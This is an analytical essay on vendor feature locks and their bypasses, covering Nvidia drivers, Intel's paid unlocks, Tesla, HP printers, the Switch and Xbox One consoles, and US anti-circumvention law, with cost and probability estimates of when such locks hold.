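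The old workaround probably did not force Nvidia to drop the restriction. Nvidia had tolerated the workaround for a long time, and the restriction was probably not worth much. Each GeForce card could serve only one virtual machine, and the server's own operating system needed another card, so a company that wanted 24 virtual desktops would have needed at least 25 cards. Companies save money by sharing one card among several virtual machines, and Nvidia still reserved that function for its professional and data-centre cards.

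So the end of a restriction doesn't always show that it was too weak. Nvidia may have decided that blocking passthrough annoyed GeForce owners more than it helped sales of other cards.

### Direct transfers between gaming cards

Another limit in Nvidia's driver affects AI work more directly. Cards that run one model together exchange data fastest when they can read and write each other's memory, which is called peer-to-peer transfer. Otherwise the data has to pass through the host computer's processor and memory.

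Nvidia's driver did not allow peer-to-peer transfers between RTX 4090 gaming cards. In 2024 Tiny Corp, a startup that builds AI computers, published a modified driver that did. *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) calls the restriction a "soft lock" because it was in the driver, not the hardware.

This limit worked only if owners ran the driver as Nvidia supplied it. Tiny Corp changed the driver itself, whereas vgpu_unlock had given it false information. The cards worked with the altered driver, so their signed firmware can't have been enforcing the limit.

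The benefit depends on how much data the cards have to exchange. *patching nvidias driver and vllm to enable p2p on consumer gpus* (2026) reports that two older RTX 3090s produced 10 to 30 percent more output with a 35-billion-parameter language model after a similar change. The author also had to modify the program that ran the model. *Dual RTX 5090 TP=2* reports an average gain of only about 2.7 percent on two RTX 5090s, which could be noise.

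The results could differ so much because some models and programs require fewer exchanges between cards, and so gain less from faster ones. As a rough calculation, suppose direct transfers halve the time that the cards spend exchanging data. For an overall gain of 30 percent, the cards must have spent about 46 percent of their time on exchanges before the change. For a gain of 10 percent, they must have spent about 18 percent, and for 2.7 percent, only about 5 percent.

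Both tests used two cards, and the limit probably matters more to a company with hundreds of cards than to a hobbyist with two. In *Standard nVidia CUDA tests fail with dual RTX 4090 Linux box*, a thread on Nvidia's forum, users reported that two RTX 4090s could train models with an official driver, but they expected the lack of peer-to-peer transfers to be a handicap with more than two.

### Hobbyists and companies

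All of these driver limits had workarounds that an ordinary owner could use. The limits may still have worked, because Nvidia loses money only when a workaround replaces a sale of the more expensive product. A student who shares a gaming card between four virtual machines at home would not have bought a data-centre card anyway, and the bypass may even have been a reason to buy the gaming card. Sharp could tolerate a few unlocked DVD players for the same reason.

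A company has more to gain from a bypass than a student, but also more to lose if it fails, since the student would lose only an evening. For example, a company that runs desktops for 500 designers on 30 cards could save about $280,000 at 2018 prices by buying gaming cards ($700 each) instead of data-centre cards (nearly $10,000 each), if the gaming cards could handle the same load. It would still owe Nvidia $125,000 a year for licences. If each designer costs $400 a day, a fault that stopped everyone's work for a day and a half would cost $300,000, more than the company saved on the cards.

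#### Support

The company would also have to fix such a fault without Nvidia's help. A vGPU subscription includes technical support, upgrades and security patches, but Nvidia says in its FAQ that it does not support the use of unapproved cards in virtual machines that serve desktops to businesses or schools. Proxmox, which makes a virtualization system, warned its users that they might not get enterprise support even with valid licences, because Nvidia had not approved its platform at the time.

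The makers of professional design software also test it on approved cards. Notebookcheck gave this as a reason vgpu_unlock could not fully replace the official product, and Tom's Hardware doubted the quality of any commercial desktop service built on unlocked gaming cards. Much of what a company buys from Nvidia is therefore the assurance that the system will work and that someone will repair it, which a bypass can't provide.

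#### Contracts and audits

Under the software agreement from NVIDIA (2024), a company is in breach if an authorised user does something that would be a breach had the company done it. An engineer who secretly breaks the terms can therefore put the whole company in breach. The special terms for vGPU, also from NVIDIA (2024), are part of this agreement. Some countries also have laws against breaking digital locks.

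For some related products, Nvidia can ask customers to prove that they comply with its licence terms. Under the terms for AI Enterprise, a package of AI software, a customer that swaps old licences for new ones must stop using the old ones, and Nvidia can demand a certificate of compliance signed by one of the customer's officers. An officer who signed a false certificate would be taking a personal risk to save the company some licence fees. The terms for NMX-M, another product licensed per GPU, require customers to provide information on written request so that Nvidia can check their compliance.

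Cloud companies have a further reason to comply, because they need to buy Nvidia's chips. Saving $50 or $250 a year per licence would presumably not be worth endangering that supply. Microsoft Azure and Alibaba Cloud include the vGPU licence in their service, and Nvidia uses a partner programme to license companies that host or resell vGPU.

#### Whether companies pay

These terms establish what Nvidia may demand, but not how often it checks or sues. The evidence that most companies pay is indirect. Five years after vgpu_unlock appeared, Nvidia still publishes prices for vGPU licences and large cloud companies still offer the product, which would be hard to explain if the tool had destroyed the market.

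Nvidia relies on contracts alone mostly for arrangements that need the $10 licence. For workstation licences, which cost 25 times as much, the driver enforces the limit. Nvidia may just have decided that the cheap licences weren't worth policing, so its reliance on contracts doesn't necessarily show that it trusts its customers.

Even Nvidia can't easily measure compliance where only a contract enforces the licence terms, because the virtual machines never request a licence. Its pricing guide lets administrators count their users by any reliable method, so Nvidia depends largely on what customers report.

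The public record is also skewed towards hobbyists, who publish their bypasses, often proudly, while a company that used one would have good reason to hide it. The small number of known corporate cases is therefore only weak evidence that companies comply. Companies have ignored Nvidia's ban on using GeForce cards in data centres, but that was easier because the cards worked normally without any modification.

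#### Companies that cannot buy the official product

Support and contracts give Nvidia less influence over a company that can't legally buy its best chips. Such a company may get no support anyway, may be beyond the practical reach of Nvidia's lawyers, and can't choose the official product just to avoid trouble. A modified driver may be its cheapest way to get more out of the cards it has.

Companies in China reportedly use RTX 3090s and 4090s for AI, and Gupta and colleagues argue that drivers like Tiny Corp's could make data centres built on these cards more effective. The two-card tests suggest that the gain could be anything from negligible to substantial, depending on how the companies divide the work across the cards.

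Their main example, though, is Tencent, one of China's largest technology companies, which did not need the bypass. Tencent trained its Hunyuan-Large model on Nvidia's H20, a data-centre chip that US export rules allowed it to buy at the time. The H20 had 96 GB of memory, four times as much as an RTX 4090, and Tencent's training program used direct transfers between the chips. Tencent had little reason to build a system from modified gaming cards while it could buy H20s, so its choice is poor evidence of what it would have done without them.

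## Intel's paid feature unlocks

Intel has twice tried to sell a code that switches on circuits already inside a processor, whereas Nvidia rents vGPU licences to companies from a server. Intel's first scheme was for owners of cheap home computers and its second was for companies with servers. The press criticised both schemes and Intel dropped them, but nobody is known to have broken either lock.

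### The $50 upgrade card

In September 2010 a reader of the technology site Engadget noticed a $50 card at Best Buy, an American electronics chain. Hollister (2010) reported in *Intel wants to charge $50 to unlock stuff* that the card let owners of computers with Intel's new Pentium G6951 processor download software that enabled more of the chip. The software added a fourth megabyte of cache and Hyper-Threading, which lets each of the chip's two cores work on two instruction streams at once.

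Intel called this the Intel Upgrade Service. The Register's *Intel trials downloadable CPU upgrades* (2010) described it as a pilot with a few computer makers in the United States, Canada, the Netherlands and Spain. The owner ran a small installer, typed in the code from the card and restarted the computer. According to WikiChip's *Upgrade Service*, Intel's server checked the code. The upgrade was tied to the motherboard, not the processor, and the computer probably stored it there. An owner who replaced the board therefore lost the upgrade and had to ask for a new code.

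The card was poor value. HotHardware's *Intel Test Marketing Artificially Constrained "Upgradeable" Processors* gave the wholesale price of the very similar G6950 as $87. For $51 more, a computer maker could buy a Core i3-550, which had everything the upgraded Pentium had and ran 400 MHz faster. The lesser Core i3-530 roughly matched the upgraded Pentium and cost only $15 to $20 more than the G6951, according to PC Perspective's *Software Defined Silicon Rides Again, Meet Intel On Demand*. Anyone who used the card paid more in total than someone who chose the better chip at the start, as did people who bought a 486SX and later added a 487SX.

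Critics objected more to the principle than the price. *Intel to Pilot Chip Upgrade Program* (Burt, 2010) reported that the writer Cory Doctorow called the idea "fundamentally anti-private-property" because it treated the buyer of a chip as someone who merely had permission to use it. Intel replied that the card saved people from buying a new computer or taking the old one in for a physical upgrade. The Register saw nothing wrong with the scheme as long as Intel didn't promise the higher performance at the outset, and observed that the angriest people were the least likely to buy such a computer.

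Intel expanded the service in 2011 despite the outcry, mostly with upgrades that raised the processor's clock speed. In *Intel to Offer CPU Upgrades via Software for Selected Models*, Vättö (2011) listed gains of 10 to 23 percent on three more processors. If the price was still $50, the owner of a $65 Pentium would pay 77 percent more for at most 23 percent more speed. Vättö thought the upgrade could make sense for someone whose computer maker offered no choice of processor.

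Intel sold the 2011 upgrades through resellers, who set their own prices. It told CRN that the reception of the pilot had been "generally positive" (*Intel Adds Core i3, Pentium Processors To Upgrade Service Program*). Intel gave no figures, though the description could be true of the people who bought the card. One reseller liked the idea of a new source of revenue, but another could not imagine telling a customer that the service was a benefit. According to WikiChip, Intel discontinued the service in 2013, though other accounts put the end as early as 2011.

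### What On Demand sold

Intel tried again with its Xeon server processors, in a scheme it first called Software Defined Silicon and later Intel On Demand. The scheme launched in January 2023 with the fourth generation of Xeon Scalable processors, and 36 of the 52 new models supported it, according to HPCwire's *Intel's Rental Service on Chips Could Face Buyer Backlash* (2023). Those 36 cost between $624 and $10,710 before any upgrade.

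Most of the features for sale were accelerators, circuits that do one kind of work faster or more efficiently than the general-purpose cores.

| Feature | Purpose |
|---|---|
| QuickAssist Technology | Compresses and encrypts data |
| Dynamic Load Balancer | Distributes work within the processor |
| Data Streaming Accelerator | Moves and transforms data |
| In-Memory Analytics Accelerator | Speeds up databases and analytics |
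| Software Guard Extensions (512 GB) | Isolates programs' data in encrypted memory |
| Virtual RAID on CPU (fifth generation only) | Combines several storage drives |

Customers could either buy a permanent activation or pay for what they used. Permanent activations were available at the factory or later. Intel listed Supermicro among the sellers of permanent activation, and HPE and phoenixNAP among those charging by use. Lenovo offered both.

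Intel justified the scheme by saying that customers often don't know on the first day whether their software will use an accelerator. Ronak Singhal, a senior fellow at the company, told reporters that On Demand let customers avoid paying for something they weren't going to use. Tom's Hardware's *Intel Officially Introduces Pay-As-You-Go Chip Licensing* pointed out that the scheme also benefited Intel, which could make fewer models.

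The later upgrade was useful only to customers who were unsure whether they needed an accelerator when they bought the server and then turned out to need it. Customers who already knew they needed one could buy a Xeon with everything enabled, and those who knew they didn't could leave the accelerator off.

### How a licence reached the chip

On Demand probably matters more for its design than for its sales, since some proposals for licensing AI chips take it as a model. Lenovo's *Using Intel on Demand* (2024) describes what a customer had to do to add features to an existing server:

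1. Order the features and receive an authorisation code by email.
2. Look up the processor's PPIN (Protected Processor Inventory Number), which identifies that one chip.
3. Enter the code, the PPIN and details of the server on Lenovo's website, which generates an activation key.
4. Install the key through the server's management software.
5. Turn the server's power off and on again.

According to the Linux kernel documentation (2022), the computer first sends the processor a certificate for checking licences, and then the licence. The processor stores both in non-volatile memory, which keeps its contents when the power is off. Its On Demand hardware checks the licence against the certificate and, if the check succeeds, updates the processor's configuration. A full restart then activates the feature.

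According to Intel (2022), a licence includes a 64-bit identifier, the processor's PPIN, a list of features, and a code that marks the licence as permanent or metered. The licence is signed, so a customer who copies it and substitutes another processor's PPIN makes the signature invalid. Lenovo's manual includes an error message for an activation key with the wrong PPIN.

This design avoids the weakness that vgpu_unlock exploited, because the processor checks the licence against its own number. The driver on the host computer only relays messages, so modifying it doesn't help the owner.

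Intel calls the licensed features "fuse bundles" in its documentation, which suggests that a licence overrides settings Intel made with fuses at the factory, much like the second set of fuses in AMD's patent. Intel used signatures instead of the secret number AMD proposed for each chip, so there was no secret for an attacker to guess on each processor. However, anyone who stole the signing key could presumably make licences for many processors.

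The chip also counts failed attempts to install a licence and limits how many it allows between restarts. The field for this limit is three bits wide, so it can't exceed seven. If a restart takes five minutes, the 47 billion guesses in AMD's example would take about 64,000 years instead of 18 months. Guessing a valid signature is far harder than that anyway, so the limit is probably more useful against someone who sends the chip many malformed licences to find a flaw in how it checks them.

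#### Reports from the chip

The processor can also produce, on request, a state certificate listing its installed licences. Lenovo's customers could upload this to the company's website so that Lenovo's records matched the chip. For metered features, the processor produces a second certificate with a counter of how long each feature has been in use and a master counter of how long the processor has been powered on. By default, each counter goes up by one every second. The counters are 32 bits long, so at that rate one would take 136 years to run out and restart at zero.

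A customer could try to edit a certificate on its way to the seller. Supported processors can prove that they are genuine and supply hashes of the memory that holds their certificates, signed if the seller's software requests it. An altered certificate would not match its hash. But someone has to send these reports, and they pass through computers run by the customer or a hosting company. If the reports stop, the seller has to rely on the contract.

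A permanent licence needs less cooperation. Because the chip stores it, it would presumably keep working if Intel shut down the whole service.

Because each licence was tied to one chip, a customer whose processor failed needed a new key to move the features to a replacement. The customer got one by entering the old and new PPINs on Lenovo's website. The steps in the manual do not disable anything on the old processor, so Lenovo apparently had to trust that it was defective or check this in some other way. The chip can enforce a licence's terms but cannot check whether the seller had good reason to issue it.

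### Why Intel gave it up

According to TechSpot, Intel archived the On Demand code repository on 10 November 2025, which meant it no longer planned to maintain the project. The press noticed three months later, when the Linux news site Phoronix came across the archived page. PenguinPulse's *Intel Archives Approximately Two Dozen Open-Source Projects* (2026) dates the reports to February.

The archiving alone would be weak evidence that On Demand had failed. Tom's Hardware's *Intel shutters open source evangelism program and archives key community projects* reported that Intel was closing many projects at the time as part of a restructuring. Killian's *Intel Appears To Kill Pay-To-Unlock CPU Feature Model* offers stronger evidence, noting that Intel left On Demand out of its next generation, the Xeon 6, which was already on sale.

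Intel gave little public explanation for ending the scheme, so the reasons suggested for it are commentators' guesses. Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative* reports that server buyers disliked paying again for circuits they already had, and says the scheme probably never became popular. TechRadar's *'Widely panned' is an understatement! Intel kills pay-as-you-go hardware upgrades* says that large cloud companies showed little interest. It doesn't cite any company or sales figure, but the claim is plausible because AMD did not charge extra for features on its competing server chips.

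When the scheme was new, the analyst Joseph Byrne predicted in *It's On Demand and Nobody Asked for It* that On Demand would fade away because of paperwork rather than anger. Byrne argued that small buyers would not put up with the administrative cost, and that large buyers could spread it over many servers but didn't need to upgrade processors after buying them.

Lenovo's manual supports Byrne's point about paperwork. Every processor in a server had to have the same features, so a company with 500 two-processor servers would have needed licences for 1,000 separate chips. It would also have had to restart every server. Software could automate some of this, but buying the right model at the start avoided all of it. Byrne deserves some credit for saying so in advance. However, On Demand would have ended in much the same way if buyers had simply resented it, so its end doesn't prove Byrne right.

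### What an unbroken lock proves

A commenter on MBCook's (2010) Slashdot post *Intel Wants To Charge $50 To Unlock Your CPU's Full Capabilities* thought someone would probably crack the 2010 lock eventually, and Doctorow wondered whether Intel would sue whoever did. No public bypass seems to have followed. There is less evidence about On Demand, but when the scheme ended, Killian hoped someone would find a "jailbreak" for the locked Xeons, and so presumably didn't know of one.

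Intel's locks may have survived because hardly anyone tried to break them, so their survival alone doesn't show that they were strong. Suppose, for illustration, that each serious attacker has a 5 percent chance of breaking a weak lock and a 0.1 percent chance of breaking a strong one. A weak lock would have a 0.6 percent chance of surviving 100 independent attempts, and a strong one a 90 percent chance. If a lock did survive them, someone who had thought it equally likely to be weak or strong should now be more than 99 percent sure that it is strong. The chances of surviving only two attempts would be 90 percent for a weak lock and nearly 100 percent for a strong one, so after two failed attempts the same person should be only about 52 or 53 percent sure.

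Nobody knows how many people seriously tried to break Intel's locks, since those who fail rarely announce it, but the number was probably small. Breaking the Upgrade Service saved an owner $50, and a buyer who wanted the extra speed could have bought a Core i3 instead for $15 to $20 more. People skilled enough to attack the lock were also likely to choose their own processors, and had no reason to buy a G6951 except for the challenge.

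The value of bypassing On Demand is harder to estimate, because Intel did not answer HPCwire's questions about prices. A bypass can't have been worth more to a buyer than the extra cost of a fully enabled Xeon. For many owners it was worth nothing, because their software didn't use the accelerators. Ordinary cores can also compress or encrypt data, though less efficiently. Companies that could have used the accelerators had the same reasons as Nvidia's vGPU customers to avoid an unsupported modification. Hobbyists publish most bypasses, but they tend to get server processors second-hand, and many of these Xeons are probably still in service.

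A lock that has gone years without a known bypass is not necessarily strong. The CMP 170HX's memory lock had none by 2025, four years in, but was bypassed in 2026.

On Demand's design is a better argument for its durability. The chip checks a signature and its own identity, and the owner's software cannot change the result, which rules out the simple methods that defeated Nvidia's driver checks. But the published documents mostly describe how a computer communicates with the chip, so they would not reveal a mistake in the firmware or circuits that carry out the check. A mistake of that kind, in code that Nvidia had signed, made it possible to unlock the CMP 170HX.

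Interest in breaking On Demand could still grow. As Killian points out, Intel will eventually stop supporting the service, and owners of locked Xeons will then be unable to buy the features. A bypass would be the only way to unlock them on those chips, which by then should be cheap enough for hobbyists to risk ruining a few.

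## Locks on processors, cars, printers and consoles

Nobody is known to have broken Intel's paid locks. But when Intel launched desktop processors in November 2021 with a feature that was disabled and not for sale, reviewers had it working on launch day. Intel had disabled it in firmware that other companies could change.

### Firmware and fuses: AVX-512 on Alder Lake

Most of Intel's Alder Lake processors combined fast performance cores with smaller efficiency cores. Only the performance cores had circuits for AVX-512, a set of instructions that work on 512 bits at once, or sixteen 32-bit numbers. An operating system can't tell in advance whether a program will use these instructions, so it might run one that does on an efficiency core, where the program would fail and could crash the computer. Intel therefore disabled AVX-512 on every core and told reporters it would do so with fuses.

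Cutress and Frumusanu (2021), in *The Intel 12th Gen Core i9-12900K Review*, tested this and found that Intel had not used fuses. On an ASUS motherboard, AVX-512 worked as long as the efficiency cores were off. They concluded that Intel had only hidden an option in the basic firmware it gives motherboard makers to adapt for their own boards. ASUS, Gigabyte and ASRock had found the option, and MSI soon offered it too. Intel had assumed its partners would not find the option or would leave it alone. But these companies compete, and had probably designed their boards to supply the extra power that AVX-512 draws.

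Few owners gained much from enabling AVX-512, because most programs don't use it and would have run slower without the efficiency cores. A reader commenting on a later Tom's Hardware article said that, in one mathematical benchmark, a top Alder Lake chip was about 12 percent slower with all its cores and no AVX-512 than with AVX-512 and only its performance cores.

Intel's concern about crashes doesn't fully explain its decision to drop AVX-512. Tom's Hardware's *MSI Re-Enables AVX-512 Support on Alder Lake CPUs* notes that some cheaper models, such as the Core i5-12400, had no efficiency cores. Cutress and Frumusanu suggest that dropping the feature also saved Intel some testing. If so, some chips may have had faulty AVX-512 circuits that nobody had checked, as may have happened with the 486SX.

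Within three months Intel issued new microcode (firmware that controls the processor itself) to disable AVX-512 again. Klotz reported in *Intel BIOS Updates Officially Disable Alder Lake's AVX-512 Capabilities* that in one test, a motherboard's menu still offered the feature but selecting it had no effect. Owners could keep AVX-512 by not updating. In early February 2022, MSI released firmware for one board that let owners choose which microcode to load, according to TechPowerUp's *MSI Partially Reenables AVX-512 Support for Alder Lake-S Processors* (2022). The chip evidently still accepted the older microcode, so rollback protection was either missing or not in use.

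Intel then decided to use fuses after all, Fudzilla (2022) reported on 7 March, four months after the launch. Intel said in *Is AVX-512 Fused Off on Alder Lake Client Products?* that the change would cover laptop chips and most desktop chips, and admitted that it had not fused some early ones.

No one seems to have bypassed these fuses since. The attack on the CMP 170HX shows that altering fuse settings is possible, but hardly anyone would risk ruining a processor for 12 percent more speed in a few programs.

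The fuses did not affect chips already sold, whose owners could keep AVX-512 if they avoided the new microcode. They also had to watch for operating system updates, because an operating system can load microcode too. In June 2022 a user of Ubuntu Linux complained in Launchpad's *intel-microcode update disables AVX-512 on Alder Lake* (2022) that a software update had removed AVX-512, and asked for a way to block such updates.

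### A physical attack on one car

Intel has little influence over a processor it has sold if the owner refuses updates. Tesla has more ways to respond to a bypass because its cars stay in contact with its servers.

Tesla sells software unlocks for equipment already in the car. In 2023, Tom's Hardware's *Unpatchable AMD Chip Flaw Unlocks Paid Tesla Feature Upgrades* listed prices of $300 for a heated steering wheel and heated rear seats on one version of the Model 3, $2,000 for faster acceleration on a Model Y, and $15,000 for Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's most advanced driver-assistance software. That August, three doctoral students at the Technische Universität Berlin and an independent researcher showed they could turn on the rear seat heaters without paying.

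Werling, Kühnapfel and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking an Electric Vehicle in 2023*, attacked Tesla's infotainment computer, which runs the touchscreen. As with the firmware on Nvidia's chips, each piece of software verifies the next, beginning with code built permanently into the AMD processor. The researchers thought Tesla had done this well. But every check depends on the processor carrying out its instructions correctly, and they made it fail at a crucial moment by disturbing its power supply. The processor then accepted software they had altered. No software update can fix this, because the weakness is in the chip.

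The attack required wiring equipment to the computer's circuit board. It also had to be repeated whenever the computer restarted, which Tesla told the researchers was a relief. But the changed seat setting survived a restart, and the researchers thought someone could build a small add-on board to make the attack easier. Someone would still have to install a board in every car.

Full control of the infotainment computer did not unlock everything, because a second computer, the gateway, stores the list of features the owner has paid for, and some entries can change only with Tesla's signature. In the version the researchers tested, the seat heaters did not require one. Tesla couldn't repair the AMD chip, but it told the researchers that it had added the signature requirement for seat heaters in release 2022.44, so an updated car would already have resisted this unlock by the time they presented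 it.

#### What Tesla could do from its servers

Each Tesla uses its own credentials to log in to the company's servers, through which Tesla updates the car and grants or withdraws services. Werling and colleagues extracted the credentials from their car, which Tom's Hardware explained might let a written-off car back onto Tesla's charging network. But the credentials are tied to one car's identification number, so Tesla could presumably block them without affecting other customers. A heated seat is harder to control this way because it works without a server.

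Tesla had already used updates against a simpler bypass. Ingenext sold a plug-in device that gave a Model 3 about 50 more horsepower for half the $2,000 that Tesla charged. Electrek (2020) reported in August that a Tesla update now detected the device and warned owners about an "incompatible vehicle modification". About a week later, Ingenext had a new module that avoided detection, though its founder told Electrek that Tesla's patch was very good.

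In 2026 Tesla faced a larger wave of devices, costing around €500 each, that enabled FSD in countries where regulators had not approved it. According to Electrek's *Tesla cracks down on FSD hacking devices, remotely shuts down access*, Tesla searched cars' logs for signs of the devices and removed FSD remotely. It told owners in China that the ban was permanent, even if they had paid for FSD. Some banned owners may have regained the feature, according to reports relayed in late August by Basenor, a seller of Tesla accessories, in *Tesla Reactivating FSD for Users Banned Over CAN Bus Hacks* (2026).

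Tesla could undo a bypass after it had worked, as these bans show, but Nvidia could not do the same to miners who kept an old driver. We can't tell from the bans how many owners Tesla missed, because owners whose devices go undetected have no reason to report them.

### Printers and repeated updates

HP also changed its printers after selling them, but the customers affected were ordinary users who had not modified anything. HP earns little on many of its printers and much more on ink, so it loses money when customers buy cheaper cartridges from other companies. Its printers use a system called Dynamic Security to reject cartridges with chips or circuitry that HP did not make.

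In September 2016, some HP customers suddenly found that they could not print. Fortune (2016) reported that the backlash led HP to promise an optional update to remove the block. HP's chief operating officer admitted that the company should have explained why it introduced the feature. According to TechSpot, HP says the feature protects the printing experience and reduces counterfeiting.

Another HP update, in November 2020, enabled or re-enabled Dynamic Security on some models, and according to TechSpot it blocked cartridges that had previously worked. A rival manufacturer can respond with a replacement chip that the updated printer accepts, but HP can then change the check again. The rival therefore has to keep redesigning its chip, whereas an ordinary bypass can be reused. In the meantime, cartridges already in shops or customers' drawers may stop working.

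The lock can be effective even if every replacement chip eventually works. Suppose a rival cartridge costs $15 and HP's costs $35 (both prices are invented). A customer whose rival cartridge fails at once has to buy HP's as well. Trying the rival cartridge first is still cheaper on average unless it fails more than 57 percent of the time. But an office that has to print a contract today may pay the extra $20 to avoid even a small risk of failure.

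#### The lawsuits

The updates led to lawsuits. HP settled one in America for $1.5 million and promised not to reactivate Dynamic Security on the affected models, according to Wirth Consulting's *HP Printer Owners Eligible for Class-Action Settlement Payment*. In September 2022 HP also settled with Euroconsumers (2022), a group of consumer organisations from Belgium, Italy, Spain and Portugal. The group had complained that HP did not properly tell buyers that their printers would reject some cartridges.

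The 2020 update led to another American case, in which customers compared HP's updates to malware. The parties agreed to settle in August 2024, according to RTM World's *HP Escapes Monetary Penalties in Class-Action Settlement*, and a judge approved the settlement in 2025. HP admitted no wrongdoing and paid $740,000, a trivial sum for a company of its size. Three plaintiffs received $5,000 each and their lawyers received $725,000, according to Slashdot's *HP Escapes Customer Payouts in Printer-Bricking Lawsuit Settlement*. Most affected customers received nothing.

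The settlement also lets owners of certain models decline updates that contain Dynamic Security. According to PC Gamer, only these owners and those with printers made before 2016 can opt out. HP can no longer count on new checks reaching those printers, so rival chips that work in them now should keep working. A vendor that relies on repeated updates needs both the technical means and the legal right to deliver them.

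### Two consoles

A game console checks a program's signature to confirm that the console's maker has approved it. This is simpler than detecting what a program is doing, as Nvidia's mining limiter had to. Signature checks protect the maker's income from games and make cheating harder. The first check happens in the boot ROM, the chip's permanent start-up code.

#### The Nintendo Switch

The Nintendo Switch, which went on sale in March 2017, used Nvidia's Tegra X1 chip. On 23 April 2018, Kate Temkin of the group ReSwitched published details of a flaw in the chip's boot ROM. The code did not properly limit how much data it accepted in a recovery mode, so an owner could make the console run unapproved software before Nintendo's later protections started.

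Nvidia and Nintendo could not repair consoles already sold. According to The Register's *I got 99 secure devices but a Nintendo Switch ain't one* (2018), the boot ROM accepts small patches at the factory but none afterwards. Engadget's *Hackers find an 'unpatchable' way to breach the Nintendo Switch* (2018) put the number already shipped at 14.8 million. The vendor could not correct the boot ROM because it had been made permanent, which also kept owners from changing it.

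Another group, fail0verflow, said the flaw was so obvious that several people had discovered it independently, according to GamesIndustry.biz. The hackers had told Google, Nintendo and Nvidia about the flaw roughly three months before publication, but the warning could help only consoles still in production.

Nintendo fixed new consoles at the factory by storing corrections in fuses, according to HotHardware's *Nintendo Switch With BootROM Patch Hits Retail*. Some of these consoles shipped with older system software that had a different flaw, which hackers could still try to exploit, although Nintendo had largely fixed it in a later version.

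Packet Storm's *The Unpatchable Exploit That Makes Every Current Nintendo Switch Hackable* noted that Nintendo could also detect altered consoles and ban them from its online services. A ban would matter to someone who wanted to cheat in online games, but much less to someone who played alone.

#### The Xbox One

Microsoft's Xbox One went more than 12 years without a comparable public break, from its release in November 2013 until March 2026, while the Switch went 13 months.

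Microsoft engineer Tony Chen explained the Xbox One's security design in a 2019 talk. According to *The 'Unhackable' Xbox One Finally Got Hacked* (2026), the central idea was that no layer should rely on another being secure, so that one mistake would not expose the whole system. Dave Weston, Microsoft's director of operating system security, called the console "the most secure product Microsoft has ever produced" (quoted in OpenCritic's *The Xbox One, Once Dubbed Microsoft’s “Most Secure Product Ever”*).

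Security researcher Markus Gaasedelen broke the console's security with a physical attack that exploited the same faulty assumption as the Tesla attack. He disturbed the chip's power supply twice in quick succession, which made the boot ROM skip part of its protection and then run his code. All the security layers depended on the boot ROM's fixed code, so he could run unapproved software at every level of the system and decrypt its games and firmware.

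Hacking the Xbox One took far more work than hacking the Switch. Gaasedelen had to develop new tools to see what was happening inside the chip, according to Schneier on Security's *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked* (2026). Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One* reports that his experiments involved between about 100,000 and several million restarts. At one restart per second, a million would take about 12 days. Others can learn from his results, but each owner still has to attack a physical console. TweakTown's *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally been hacked* calls the method impractical for widespread use and says it applies only to the original model.

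Microsoft can't patch this flaw either, but the Xbox One's lock lasted for as long as the company was likely to earn much from the console, which it had replaced with a new generation in 2020. Nintendo's lock failed in the Switch's second year, while the console was still selling well.

### Giving people a legal alternative

Better engineering may not be the only reason the Xbox One's locks lasted. Microsoft also let owners switch an ordinary console into a developer mode that could run programs they had written. Hobbyists could write a game or run a homemade media player without bypassing the locks, though the mode did not give them control of the system software or let them play pirated games. Nintendo offered Switch owners no such mode.

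This could matter because the people who profit from a console's flaws often didn't find them. In a blog post quoted by GamesIndustry.biz, fail0verflow wrote that its experience with past consoles had made it wary of publishing flaws, because it feared people would use them mainly for piracy and not for "homebrew", software that hobbyists write themselves. If skilled hobbyists can legally run homebrew, fewer of them may look for flaws, and pirates may have less work to copy.

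According to Packet Storm, many Switch users were eager to hack their consoles so that they could back up their saved games in case a console broke. Nintendo could have let them make backups without allowing unapproved software to run.

It is hard to say how much developer mode helped delay a break, because other factors could also have delayed it. The Xbox One had a stronger design than the Switch and no easily found flaw in its boot ROM, and many of its games were also available for PCs, where piracy was easier. Developer mode also did not deter everyone, since Gaasedelen attacked the console anyway and called hacking a new console a "rite of passage".

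Electrek argued that devices for unlocking Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) software existed because Tesla had charged for it in countries where it could not deliver it. In South Korea, some owners of Chinese-made Teslas had paid over $6,000 for a package they could not use. If Tesla won approval there, those owners would no longer need a €500 unlocking device.

A legal alternative to bypassing a lock works only when the vendor can afford to provide what people want. Microsoft lost little by allowing homebrew, but it could not have satisfied pirates without giving its games away. HP could end the demand for replacement chips by accepting every cartridge, but it has the lock to protect its ink sales.

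### Anti-circumvention law

In the United States, breaking a digital lock can be illegal even for the device's owner. Section 1201 of the copyright statute, which Congress added in 1998, forbids people to "circumvent a technological measure that effectively controls access to" a copyrighted work, according to IP Update's *Final Rule on DMCA Grants Circumvention Exemptions* (2024). Firmware is a copyrighted work, as films and music are, so a lock that controls access to the firmware of a car or a medical scanner can fall under the ban.

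Everyone who uses a reusable bypass still takes a legal risk. This risk probably matters most to companies, because their own employees might report them.

Congress allowed the Librarian of Congress, advised by the Copyright Office, to grant exemptions every three years to users whom the ban prevents from making lawful use of certain kinds of works. Each exemption lasts three years, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Exemptions to Prohibition Against Circumvention of Technological Measures*. The latest set took effect on 28 October 2024.

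Repair is one of the main uses people seek to protect. In TechNation, right-to-repair campaigner Nathan Proctor welcomed the 2024 decision to let people keep bypassing locks to fix medical equipment, despite strong opposition from manufacturers.

Such an exemption lowers the legal risk of bypassing a lock, but only for the permitted purpose. It does not lift the statute's separate ban on selling bypass tools, so a hospital technician may be allowed to bypass a lock but unable to buy a tool to do it.

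The same bypass can serve both repair and evasion. Werling and colleagues pointed out that extracting a Tesla's credentials could help independent repairers, and their attack on the same computer also turned on the seat heaters. Lawmakers can permit repair and forbid evasion, but a lock usually can't distinguish between them.

Laws other than copyright can also punish a bypass. South Korea treats the FSD devices as illegal vehicle modifications, punishable by up to two years in prison or a fine of 20 million won, about $13,200. If an owner estimates a 5 percent chance of the full fine, the expected cost is $660, which is probably more than the price of the device.

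South Korea has also tried to enforce this. In April 2026 its transport ministry asked the police to investigate after Tesla's Korean subsidiary reported the weakness, according to Asia Business Daily's *Tesla's Unauthorized Full Self-Driving Activation Prompts Investigation Request*. Schock (2026) reports in *Schwarzfahrer 🚗 Tesla-Fahrer knacken Full-Self-Driving-Sperre* that by the end of October, Seoul police had referred 80 owners to prosecutors without arresting them. The police knew of no accidents caused by the bypass.

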